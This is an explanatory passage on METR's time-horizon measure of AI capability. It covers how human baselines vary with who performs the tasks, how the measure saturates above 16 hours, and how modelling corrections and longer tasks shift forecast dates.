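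A time horizon in hours is easier to interpret than an error rate or a BLEU score. Researchers can also add longer tasks without starting a new data series, because they measure every task in the same unit. These advantages address two faults of older benchmarks, the missing human baseline and the need to abandon a test once systems master it.

The unit still depends on whose time researchers measure. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix problems in METR's own software. At a doubling time of seven months, using the maintainers' times would move a forecast date by roughly 16 to 29 months. Unlike much ordinary work, the tasks had clear goals and mostly automatic scoring. They also cover too narrow a range for researchers to use them to forecast dates for robotics or translation.

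A shortage of long tasks has also become a problem. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current task suite. If a system succeeds at nearly all the tasks, its results can show that its horizon is long but not how long. Choices in the analysis matter less. METR's correction of March 2026, described in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, lowered recent horizons by up to 20 per cent. A 20 per cent reduction delays the projected date for reaching a given horizon by only about two months if the doubling time stays the same.

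Adding tasks twice as long extends the measurable range by one doubling, which covers seven months of progress at the original pace and less if progress has sped up. These tasks take a skilled person twice as long to complete, so human baselines cost more as the horizon grows.
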